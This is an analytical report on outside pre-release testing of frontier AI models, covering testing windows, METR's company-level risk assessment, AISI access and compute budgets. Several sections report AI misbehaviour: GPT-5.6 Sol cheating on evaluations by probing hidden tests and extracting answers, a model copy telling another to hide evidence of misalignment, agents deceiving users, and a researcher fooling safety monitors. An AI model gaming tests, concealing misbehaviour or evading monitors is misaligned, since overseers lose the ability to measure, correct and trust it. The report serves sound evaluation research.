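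California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It sets no minimum testing period and does not require companies to use outside evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, but these examine the company rather than test its model, so a company could pass one while giving the people who test its model only a few days.

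### The windows on record

The table below starts from miclchen's list. Most entries in the list quote a system card or an evaluator's report. However, miclchen attributes a sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Stein et al.", when it appears in a footnote by Charnock and colleagues. The list also omits the early version of o1-preview that METR received on 26 August 2024.

Working days are all weekdays from the first day to the last, including public holidays. Where a source gives only "a week", the table counts five working days. A dash means the statement about the window does not give the version.

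| Model and release | Evaluator | Reported window | Version tested | Working days | Stated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | February 2024 checkpoint | Unknown | Google |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Red-teamers | Early March to late June | Successive snapshots | About 50 before release | OpenAI |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | o1-mini | 9 | OpenAI, METR |
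| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | o1-preview | 5 | OpenAI, METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work in one week | – | 5 | METR |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | 5 | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | Earlier checkpoints | 15 | OpenAI, METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week | – | 5 | Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic |
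| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, from 10 July | Pre-release checkpoints | 15, with access for up to 20 | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | From 22 September | Early snapshot | 5 at most | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | Snapshot | 5 at most | Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November | Early checkpoint, then the final one from 7 November | 9, of which 6 on the final one | METR |
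| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days from 13 November | Early snapshot | 6 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | – | 5 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Early snapshot | 3 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | – | 5 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | From 24 January | Two early checkpoints | 8 at most | Anthropic |
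| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | Two pre-release checkpoints | 6 | OpenAI, as miclchen quotes it |

Some of these counts depend on how one reads the source. METR tested o1-preview from Tuesday 3 September to Monday 9 September 2024, which is five working days. Counting from 26 August, when METR got an early version, gives 11 working days. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's "8 days" are presumably calendar days, because eight working days from 13 November would have ended on the day of release.

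GPT-5 is the only model in the table for which a specialist evaluator may have had 20 working days. METR had that long if its access, which began on Thursday 10 July 2025, lasted until Wednesday 6 August, the day before release. The public documents do not show clearly whether it did. METR sent OpenAI its interim results on 1 August, the 17th working day, and described the evaluation as three weeks of work, or 15 working days. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than the Code's 20 days.

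The red-teamers for GPT-4o had longer, about ten weeks before release. But OpenAI gave the period for the program as a whole, so outsiders can't tell how long any one person had the model. Excluding the GPT-4o and Gemini testers, the median of the remaining 16 windows is at most five working days, a quarter of the recommended time.

Testing windows have both lengthened and shortened. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from five days for o1-preview to 15 for o3 and GPT-5, then fell to nine for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR treated as a small step. AISI had up to five days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, six with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. AISI was partly reusing a test suite it had built and improved while testing the earlier models, so it may have done more testing in three days in February 2026 than in five days in September 2025.

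### What the table leaves out

A model appears in the table only if somebody published a duration. The table therefore omits Apollo's test of the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot, which led to the strongest recommendation any evaluator had made, and METR's test of the full o1. OpenAI's card for o1 disclosed an earlier checkpoint but gave no dates that miclchen could list. For GPT-4, OpenAI stated when it began recruiting outside experts but not how long they had the model.

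These gaps in reporting could bias the comparison in either direction. Evaluators who had little time have a reason to say so, because it explains why their conclusions are weak, while those who had plenty may not think to give the dates. Companies have the opposite incentive and may prefer not to mention a two-day test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently*, which studies twelve evaluation projects through their public documents, warns that "not documented" means unreported, not absent, and the same caution applies here.

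The table also covers only three developers. Google has one row, with no named evaluator and no countable testing period, and the other 17 rows belong to OpenAI and Anthropic. The table leaves out companies that do no outside testing or publish little about it, so it probably describes the more open companies in the industry. It is even less informative about other private arrangements, such as tests by governments that publish nothing.

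SB 53 may fill some of these gaps, since it now requires large developers to disclose something about outside evaluators' involvement. But a developer could probably comply by naming the evaluator, without giving the testing dates or the model version. The EU's AI Office may learn more about these tests than the public does, because it receives signatories' reports on their models.

Working days are only a rough measure of effort. miclchen notes that access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of evaluation, and the number of people matters too. Microsoft's red team had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 over several weeks, though Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and hardly an independent tester. Seventy people working for one week contribute 350 person-days, compared with 60 for a team of three over four weeks. But the larger group still has to do some steps in order, such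 as running a test and reading the failures before repairing the test.

### What more time buys

A short window mainly cuts off that sequence of running, reading and repairing. Charnock and colleagues add that longer access can reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, because evaluators can check whether a worrying result holds up.

METR's figure of about 70% spurious failures for o1 allows a rough estimate of what several rounds of repair would gain. Suppose that every round removes half of the spurious failures that remain. If the success rate measured at first is s, the rate after n rounds is

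s(n) = s + 0.7 × (1 − s) × (1 − 0.5^n)

A model that scores 40% at first would reach 61% after one round, 72% after two and 77% after three, with a ceiling of 82%. If the first measurement takes a working week and so does each round, the score would be 40% at the end of a five-day window and 77% at the end of a 20-day window. The weekly gain falls from 21 points to about 5, which is some evidence for a minimum of around four weeks and against requiring, say, twelve.

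The estimate is crude. Easy faults tend to be fixed first, so later rounds would probably achieve less than the formula gives. But the formula does not account for new tests, which take longer than repairs and which Apollo said it needed for Opus 4.6.

Short testing windows also make other kinds of access less useful. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with only a few days are unlikely to read and use detailed internal reports, so extra information helps them less. Evaluators also typically need more time to use deeper model access, so three days of access to a model's activations is of little use.

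### Why companies give less, and what could change that

Companies and the researchers who study their practices give four main reasons for keeping access short or shallow: the danger of leaks, the demand on staff, release dates and changes to the models during testing. Industry groups have also objected to requiring outside assessment. In March 2025, the law firm Slaughter and May reported that some of them called the external risk assessments in a draft of the Code "burdensome". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which a company promises outside stress-testing of safeguards only if it deems that a release warrants it.

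Outsiders may leak or misuse what they see, and a company may also fear embarrassment if worrying behavior becomes public. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* says that developers will not grant access to a model's internal computations because it puts trade secrets at risk. It proposes running the evaluation inside hardware that keeps data unreadable to outsiders. A standard interface would pass signals from inside the model to the evaluator without revealing the weights, and a controlled exit would limit what information leaves. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably still need to become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

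Ordinary security measures are available sooner. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists company-managed devices, staff vetting, session limits, activity logs and terms for withdrawing access. It also warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends combining layered defenses with substantial access to model internals. RUSI (2026), the British defense think tank, worked with Google's support on a matrix of access types and security risks, and proposes access tiers with shared definitions for companies and evaluators. The Code requires evaluators to have security protocols and agree to protect confidential information, and it bars companies from storing or analyzing evaluators' test runs without permission.

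These remedies address the worry about leaks fairly well, but that worry is a better explanation for shallow access than for short access. An evaluator who can see a company's classifier thresholds learns them on the first day, so a short window does little to protect them. Some risks do grow with time, such as copying a model's abilities by collecting many of its answers, but a limit on queries would address those more directly than an early end date. A longer window also allows more time for news of an unreleased product to get out, but a company could reduce that risk by telling fewer people.

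Outside testing takes up company staff time, because someone has to set up the accounts, keep an unfinished model running and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies follow a standard such as AEF-1 so that they spend less time negotiating terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends settling access rights before a review begins, which also makes it harder for a developer to restrict access after a worrying finding.

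A company that has set up accounts, contracts and logging for a one-week test would have to repeat little of that work to extend the test to four weeks, although it would still have to supervise the evaluators and keep the model available.

An evaluator who starts 20 working days before release will probably begin with a version that the company is still training, and the final version may differ from it as much as o1-preview's did. The evaluator can still use the full window by spending three weeks building and repairing tests on an early checkpoint, then running the finished suite on the release candidate in the last week. METR did something similar on a smaller scale with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

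This remedy depends on the company telling the evaluator which version is final and leaving enough days to test it. It works better for automated suites than for human red teaming, where testers have to find new attacks. Charnock and colleagues also favor stable access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that others can repeat the results. That would improve the public record but would come too late to inform the release decision.

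A company that delays a release for outside testing may lose customers to a rival, and none of the technical measures above changes that. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company that cannot spare the time could partly compensate by giving evaluators more information or deeper access, such as log-probabilities. That helps with the statistics of a test that already works, but does little for an evaluator who still has to build the scaffold or write a new test.

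Starting earlier would do more, because companies test their own models for dangerous abilities before release, and an evaluator who received the same checkpoint on the same day could work alongside the internal team. The release would then be delayed only by the time the outside evaluator needed beyond the company's own testing. If the company tested for only a week, giving the evaluator 20 business days would still postpone the release by about three weeks, but the company's own testing would also be shorter than the Code's example.

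## February to September 2026: deeper access and what still could not be measured

Evaluators who test a model in the days before its release work to the company's schedule. In February 2026 METR tried an assessment that was not tied to a release. It examined how AI agents already in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might misbehave, whether or not the public would ever use the models behind them. METR published the findings on 19 May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers 16 February to 16 March.

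### Assessing a company instead of a model

Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. It also answered a questionnaire about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its research was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote one public report on all four companies.

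This design follows from METR's argument in 2025 that a model can do harm before its release. An assessment of a company covers models the company never sells, and the company cannot shorten the work by choosing an early launch date. The assessment window was 21 weekdays, about what the EU's code of practice suggests for testing a single model, although METR may have had each model for more or less time.

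The drawback is that the public learned in mid-May what agents could do in mid-March, and METR expected the situation to get substantially worse "in the coming months". This delay is tolerable only if someone repeats the exercise often. METR lists a second one for August to October 2026.

METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. It broke this into whether the agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity. A rogue deployment requires all three, so an evaluator who can firmly rule out one doesn't need precise answers on the other two.

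On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. Agents did best where they could easily check their own progress. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research organisation Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the source code. Current agents can finish some of these tasks that would take a person weeks. Agents did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent, which are the skills a rogue deployment would need to last.

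In judging agents' motives, METR gave little weight to artificial tests of misbehavior. Apollo Research had run into a problem with such tests in January, when it could not draw a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's output kept mentioning that it was in a test. METR instead collected real incidents from system cards, the companies' private reports and cases of agents cheating on METR's own tasks. It rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and what it had done to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside an artificial scenario in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

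Incidents from real work largely avoid the problem of evaluation awareness, but the record contains only what somebody noticed and, for the private reports, only what a company told METR.

The evidence on opportunity depended mostly on the models' written reasoning. The companies' information about their models' architecture indicated that the most capable ones could not reason at length without writing it down, and METR measured how the models performed on four benchmarks without reasoning. If a model must write down a complicated plan, a monitor that reads the text has a good chance of catching it. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. A company could truthfully say this and still have accidentally exposed the reasoning to training, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6.

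METR was able to check the monitors themselves at one company, Anthropic. A METR researcher spent weeks there playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes. METR judged that monitors reading those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and concluded that a current model would find the same attacks very hard because it has to plan in text. This conclusion depends on the claim that models cannot plan without writing the plan out.

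METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have made it very robust. For METR, that would have meant hiding a large deployment from an active investigation or keeping one running while the company made shutting it down a high priority.

The second half of this conclusion is an upper bound, which METR had declined to give for o1-preview and o1. METR said the breadth of its analysis and its depth of access let it bound the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". The question also made a bound easier to defend. An agent would have had to overcome a company's full attention, at tasks in which METR had seen agents do poorly, so METR could be somewhat wrong about the models' abilities and still be right about the risk. It would have much less room for error in judging whether an agent could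 hide for a week from a company that was not looking.

### What the companies could still keep back

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, whereas OpenAI had that right over METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as notice, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. But METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

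Until it approved the use of its information, any company could leave for any reason without public notice. Readers therefore cannot know whether only four companies took part or a fifth left because it disliked its private report. This option probably made it easier to persuade companies to join an untried process. But it also means that the published findings come only from companies that were content to stay, and a company with something alarming to hide would have had the most reason to leave.

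The companies could also remove or anonymise their own non-public information. In a redaction summary statement at the top of the report, METR said that no company had removed anything important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the text. METR decided what counted as important, and called this a subjective judgement. It disclosed that companies had also removed several interesting details supporting its main claims, and that the text does not mark these removals. The statement therefore gives METR's view of whether its conclusions hold despite the removals, but not how much is missing.

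METR also said that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Its *Progress Report* says that monitoring systems were "of variable quality", but readers are unlikely to learn which company's was worst.

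A reader who commented on the executive summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems mostly right, though not because of money, since METR accepts no payment for this work, only access and free use of the models. METR needs the companies because nobody else can give it access to their unreleased models, while a company that falls out with METR can use another evaluator or none. Companies benefit from citing METR's involvement when they launch a product, but few would lose a sale without it.

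### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

On 26 June, five weeks after the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's upcoming flagship model. In terms of the model and information provided, this was some of the best access METR had reported for a test before release. According to METR, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up Codex (OpenAI's software for coding agents) and updated answers to key questions from the pilot questionnaire. For o1, METR had tested an earlier checkpoint without knowing which tool formats OpenAI had used in training.

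OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version. METR does not define the word, which presumably means without some or all of the guardrails that make a model refuse requests. Whether OpenAI trained this version differently or only switched off its filters would affect what METR could learn from it. METR also did not say how long it had the models.

Even with better access, METR did not get a usable measurement, because Sol cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had run on the same simple scaffold.

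METR usually scores cheating as failure. It also calculated the time horizon under two other rules, and the results differed widely.

| How METR treated the runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the rule can change the answer. METR's curve relates a model's success rate p on tasks of length t to its 50% time horizon:

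t₅₀ = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/k)

where k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The figures for GPT-5 implied a k of about 0.83. Suppose that a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and that it solves 8 honestly, cheats on 5 and fails 7. Counting the cheating as failure gives p = 8/20 and a horizon of about 10 hours. Leaving it out gives 8/15 and 19 hours, and counting it as success gives 13/20 and 34 hours.

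Five runs have more than tripled the estimate, and the gap for Sol was larger, at about 24 times or more. One likely reason is the curve's slope. If a model cheats mostly on long tasks, counting that as success makes it look almost as good at long tasks as at short ones. The curve then flattens and crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite. With a k of 0.4, the 13 successes out of 20 would give a horizon of 75 hours instead of 34.

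The suite also has few long tasks to constrain the curve. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, but only to 31. When METR dropped the runs with cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

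None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model did honestly, but the model might have solved some of those tasks if it had not found a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the ones it attempted honestly. A model probably cheats more on tasks it can't solve, so 71 hours is more likely too high than too low. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

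Counting cheating as success had mattered far less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, increasing its horizon by a factor of only about 1.4. That horizon was near the middle of the range that METR's tasks cover, with many honest successes and failures on either side.

More access from OpenAI would not have fixed this. METR needed longer tasks that are harder to cheat on, and instructions that discourage cheating, since it believes that the wording of tasks and prompts also affects how often a model cheats. Long tasks are expensive to build. METR mostly measures a task's length by having skilled people do it, and a single attempt at a 200-hour task takes one person five working weeks. The difficulty remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models whose full title includes the phrase "are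 getting harder to measure".

### How METR judged the risk without a measurement

METR had earlier argued that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to be dangerous. It could not make that argument for Sol, because only the lowest of the three estimates is below 20 hours, and that estimate's interval extends to 40 hours. A horizon above 20 hours does not make a model dangerous, but METR could not use Sol's horizon to show that it was safe.

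METR relied on two other kinds of evidence: benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that Sol met the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, the highest in OpenAI's framework for dangerous abilities.

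METR can check the trend without OpenAI's help, but the trend cannot show whether a particular model has departed from it. Benchmark scores could show this, but they came from OpenAI, whose model was under review. Together, the trend and the scores make it unlikely that a large jump went unnoticed. They provide little evidence about whether a moderate one did, and METR did not claim otherwise.

OpenAI claimed in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, that no model in the GPT-5.6 family reached even "High", the level below Critical, in AI self-improvement. This is a stronger claim than METR's published conclusion, which covers only Critical. A reader who saw that METR had evaluated the model and agreed that it was not too dangerous could easily have thought METR supported both claims, but nothing in METR's post supports the one about High.

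OpenAI's right of approval also mattered more once the time-horizon measurement had broken down. The terms were the same as for the GPT-5 evaluation, and METR repeated in a footnote that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The important conclusions about Sol depended on such information, because METR had based them partly on scores that OpenAI had shared, and had also learned about the model's behavior from OpenAI's internal incidents. METR again said that it had not changed any conclusions because of the review.

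OpenAI could not veto what METR wrote about the four companies in May, but a few weeks later, in June, it could veto much of what METR wrote about Sol. METR had raw reasoning and confidential answers from OpenAI in both cases, so the information it received does not explain the difference. A company can hide less in a report on four companies than in one about its own new product, and it may care more about the wording of the second.

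### Misbehavior that is easy to see

METR concentrated on what Sol could do, because it thinks the risk from current models is limited more by their capabilities than by their alignment. But the model cheated and concealed misbehavior, both in METR's tests and in incidents inside OpenAI. In one kind of incident, one copy of the model tried to instruct another to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI reported that in agentic coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though still at low rates.

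METR found this partly reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI catches its models cheating, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically seeks power. METR credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, monitoring the agents it uses internally, and telling METR about incidents. METR said it could become more concerned if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

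A sceptic could object that no result counts as good news for long under METR's approach, because misbehavior shows that the monitors work, while good behavior suggests that they may have stopped working. Similarly, a new model that remarks on being tested less often than its predecessor may be less suspicious, or may just keep its suspicions out of the text. In AISI's tests, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned being tested, but was better than its predecessors at identifying a test when asked.

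The objection has force against anyone who looks only at the number of incidents. Suppose that agents misbehave r times in every million tasks and that the monitors catch a share c of these cases. The company then sees

d = r × c

incidents. If r is 50 and c is 80%, it sees 40. Suppose that it sees only 10 with the next model. Misbehavior may have fallen to 12.5 per million while the monitors worked as well as before, or it may have stayed at 50 while the share they caught fell to 20%. The first would be excellent news and the second very bad, and d is the same in both.

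To tell them apart, an evaluator needs an independent estimate of c. In this context, METR remarked that it is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" that models are not simply getting better at evading the monitoring. An evaluator with a model and an API (a connection for sending the model prompts and receiving answers) never sees the company's monitors. An evaluator working inside the company can feed the monitors known examples of misbehavior and count how many they catch, much as METR's researcher did at Anthropic. With training records, the evaluator could also check whether incidents fell just after the company changed its training in a way that might teach concealment.

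METR is right that testing the monitors requires deep access, but deep access might not be enough. Planted examples show how well the monitors catch misbehavior the evaluator thought of, while the worry is that a model has learned to misbehave in ways the monitors miss. If the monitors catch 80% of planted examples but only 20% of the model's own misbehavior, even an evaluator with full access will overestimate how well they work. METR's reassurance about OpenAI's monitoring also soon faced a difficult test in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which METR investigated in August.

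OpenAI has partly addressed a related problem, that models may behave better in tests than with users. It takes past GPT-5.5 conversations from ChatGPT users who allow this, removes the last reply from each and has the new model write its own. An automated grader then looks for unsafe content. The model has little reason to think it is being tested, since everything before its reply comes from a real conversation. Using this method, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break its harassment policy. When it simulated GPT-5.5 the same way, the estimates typically differed from the rates in that model's real conversations by a factor of 1.2.

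The method works for common, visible faults in chat. It reveals little about an agent that works alone for hours, because it replaces only a single reply. OpenAI also could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release, because it had since changed the simulation too much. An outside evaluator repeating the work would need users' conversations, which are among the hardest things for a company to share.

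Sol's case shows why evaluators should separate what they could not see from what nobody yet knows how to test. A company can fix the first problem by giving evaluators more access, but that does not solve the second, which requires research.

| What remained uncertain | Cause | What would reduce the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete | The test: Sol cheated, and METR had few long tasks | Longer tasks that are harder to cheat on |
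| Whether OpenAI's own benchmark scores for Sol were sound | Access: METR relied on scores that OpenAI shared | Full transcripts, or a rerun by METR |
| Whether Claude Opus 4.6 behaves as well when it does not suspect a test | Mostly the test | More realistic scenarios, and versions of the model with less awareness of being tested |
| Whether later models are learning to evade monitors | Access and the test | Work inside the company, and better ways to find concealment that every monitor misses |
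| Which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring | Publication: METR avoided comparisons | An agreement that lets the evaluator name companies |

Short access can also hide inadequate tests. An evaluator who gets three days with an early checkpoint will blame the lack of time, and may learn that its tests were inadequate only when it has enough. In March, METR had already recommended that Anthropic investigate evaluation awareness and disguised reasoning more deeply. METR had seen Anthropic's unredacted report by then, and more documents would not have shown it how Opus 4.6 behaves when unobserved.

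### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as the company's first release since that call and names METR and a company called Frontier Design among the evaluators who tested it before release.

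METR had API access for 10 business days, half of what the EU's code suggests but about twice as long as the week in which it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It used five tasks, including a budget version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of how well the evaluated model reasons about conceptual arguments. The agreement was unpaid. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final wording, which also appears in the system card (METR, 2026).

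This is a third set of terms within five months. A right to edit gives the company more control than a right to remove secrets, because the company can change how a finding reads without removing any of it. METR's sign-off is the safeguard, because METR could have refused to put its name to a text it disagreed with. But readers see only the agreed version, so they cannot tell what the draft said.

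METR examined claims about whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Tests of the model provide direct evidence about the first claim but cannot settle the second, which concerns how Anthropic's staff worked in the preceding months. To check that, an evaluator needs records or interviews from inside the company.

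In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Anthropic shared non-public material, but METR (2026) did not think the company's report adequately supported its conclusion.

Anthropic stated in the Opus 5.5 system card that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. But METR had cautioned that it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. "Consistent with" is accurate but weak, because five tasks over two weeks could be consistent with an acceleration of 1.5 times and probably also with one of 2.5 times.

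METR did not try to assess the model's alignment either. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on its automated behavioral audit, which runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. The announcement mentions METR just before this claim, but METR's involvement is not evidence for it. Anthropic had recently added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to the audit, which were sensible additions after the failures of the previous months.

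In November, METR returned to the question of thresholds with much better access, including a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. They did not include Opus 5.5, so the finding does not contradict the September summary. METR disclosed in a companion paper, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

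## 2026: government institutes and access that developers can withhold

Like METR, the government institutes need a company's consent to see an unreleased model, although they belong to states that could regulate the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic released a powerful model without letting the UK's AISI test it first, and the institute had no power under its arrangements to prevent this.

### Access by agreement

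AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal power to demand a model. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The US center, CAISI, works the same way. Its parent agency, NIST, announced the center's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They gave the center access to major new models before and after release.

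A company can withdraw from such an arrangement, so an institute that wants access to its next model has reason to be careful about what it publishes on the current one. The British government has also been reluctant to say which models AISI receives. Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and on 2 January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their newest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the exchange.

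Part of the answer was already public, because Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 had described AISI's test two months earlier. In July, Narayan told Parliament that AISI had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). xAI and Meta were not on that list, which suggests but does not prove that they had not provided such access. When the government says nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether AISI tested it and kept the result private or never received it.

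Developers cannot withdraw access to models whose weights anyone can download, so the institutes can test them without permission. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of one of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3, which AISI reported was behind the leading closed US models at cyber tasks.

### The Mythos Preview tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept it off general sale because of its hacking abilities. AISI tested the model then and published results for a newer checkpoint in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint had ten attempts at each of AISI's two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must complete a long attack. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of its ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3.

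Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often the model succeeds. If the attempts were independent, 3 successes in 10 would fit any true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 would fit anything from about 26% to 88%.

The two checkpoints carried the same name and came about a month apart, but AISI at least told readers that the second was newer.

### Why a cheap test understates ability

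AISI also disclosed how much computing power it let the agents use. Evaluators usually stop an agent after it has used a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI had set the limit at 2.5 million tokens for its shorter cyber tasks.

Such limits used to matter little. In March 2026, UK AISI said that many older models got stuck early, so a bigger budget mostly made their failures more expensive. Newer models make better use of a bigger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published at the start of July, compared results across a wide range of budgets. Agents solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took as many as 50 million. No model used fewer than 30 million tokens to finish The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

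AISI estimates a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The reason is that longer tasks need more tokens even when the agent works efficiently. AISI compared the cheapest successful run on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks with the time a skilled person would need. The smallest sufficient budget B grew with human time t roughly as

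B ∝ t^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0

A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The longest task that fits within a budget B grows as B^(1/a), so a budget 20 times larger should fit tasks between 20 and about 70 times longer. The measured horizon grew only sevenfold, so the models must also have failed many long tasks that they had enough tokens to finish.

The horizon grew sevenfold when the budget grew twentyfold, so each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 1.6 on average. At that rate, an evaluator who spends half as much as a determined user would understate the horizon by a little over a third.

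The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI estimated that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that was the rate at the lower budget, they would double about every three months at the higher one.

The finding has limits. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in programming and hacking, so the finding may not apply to biology, where feedback often comes from a laboratory. Human working time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty.

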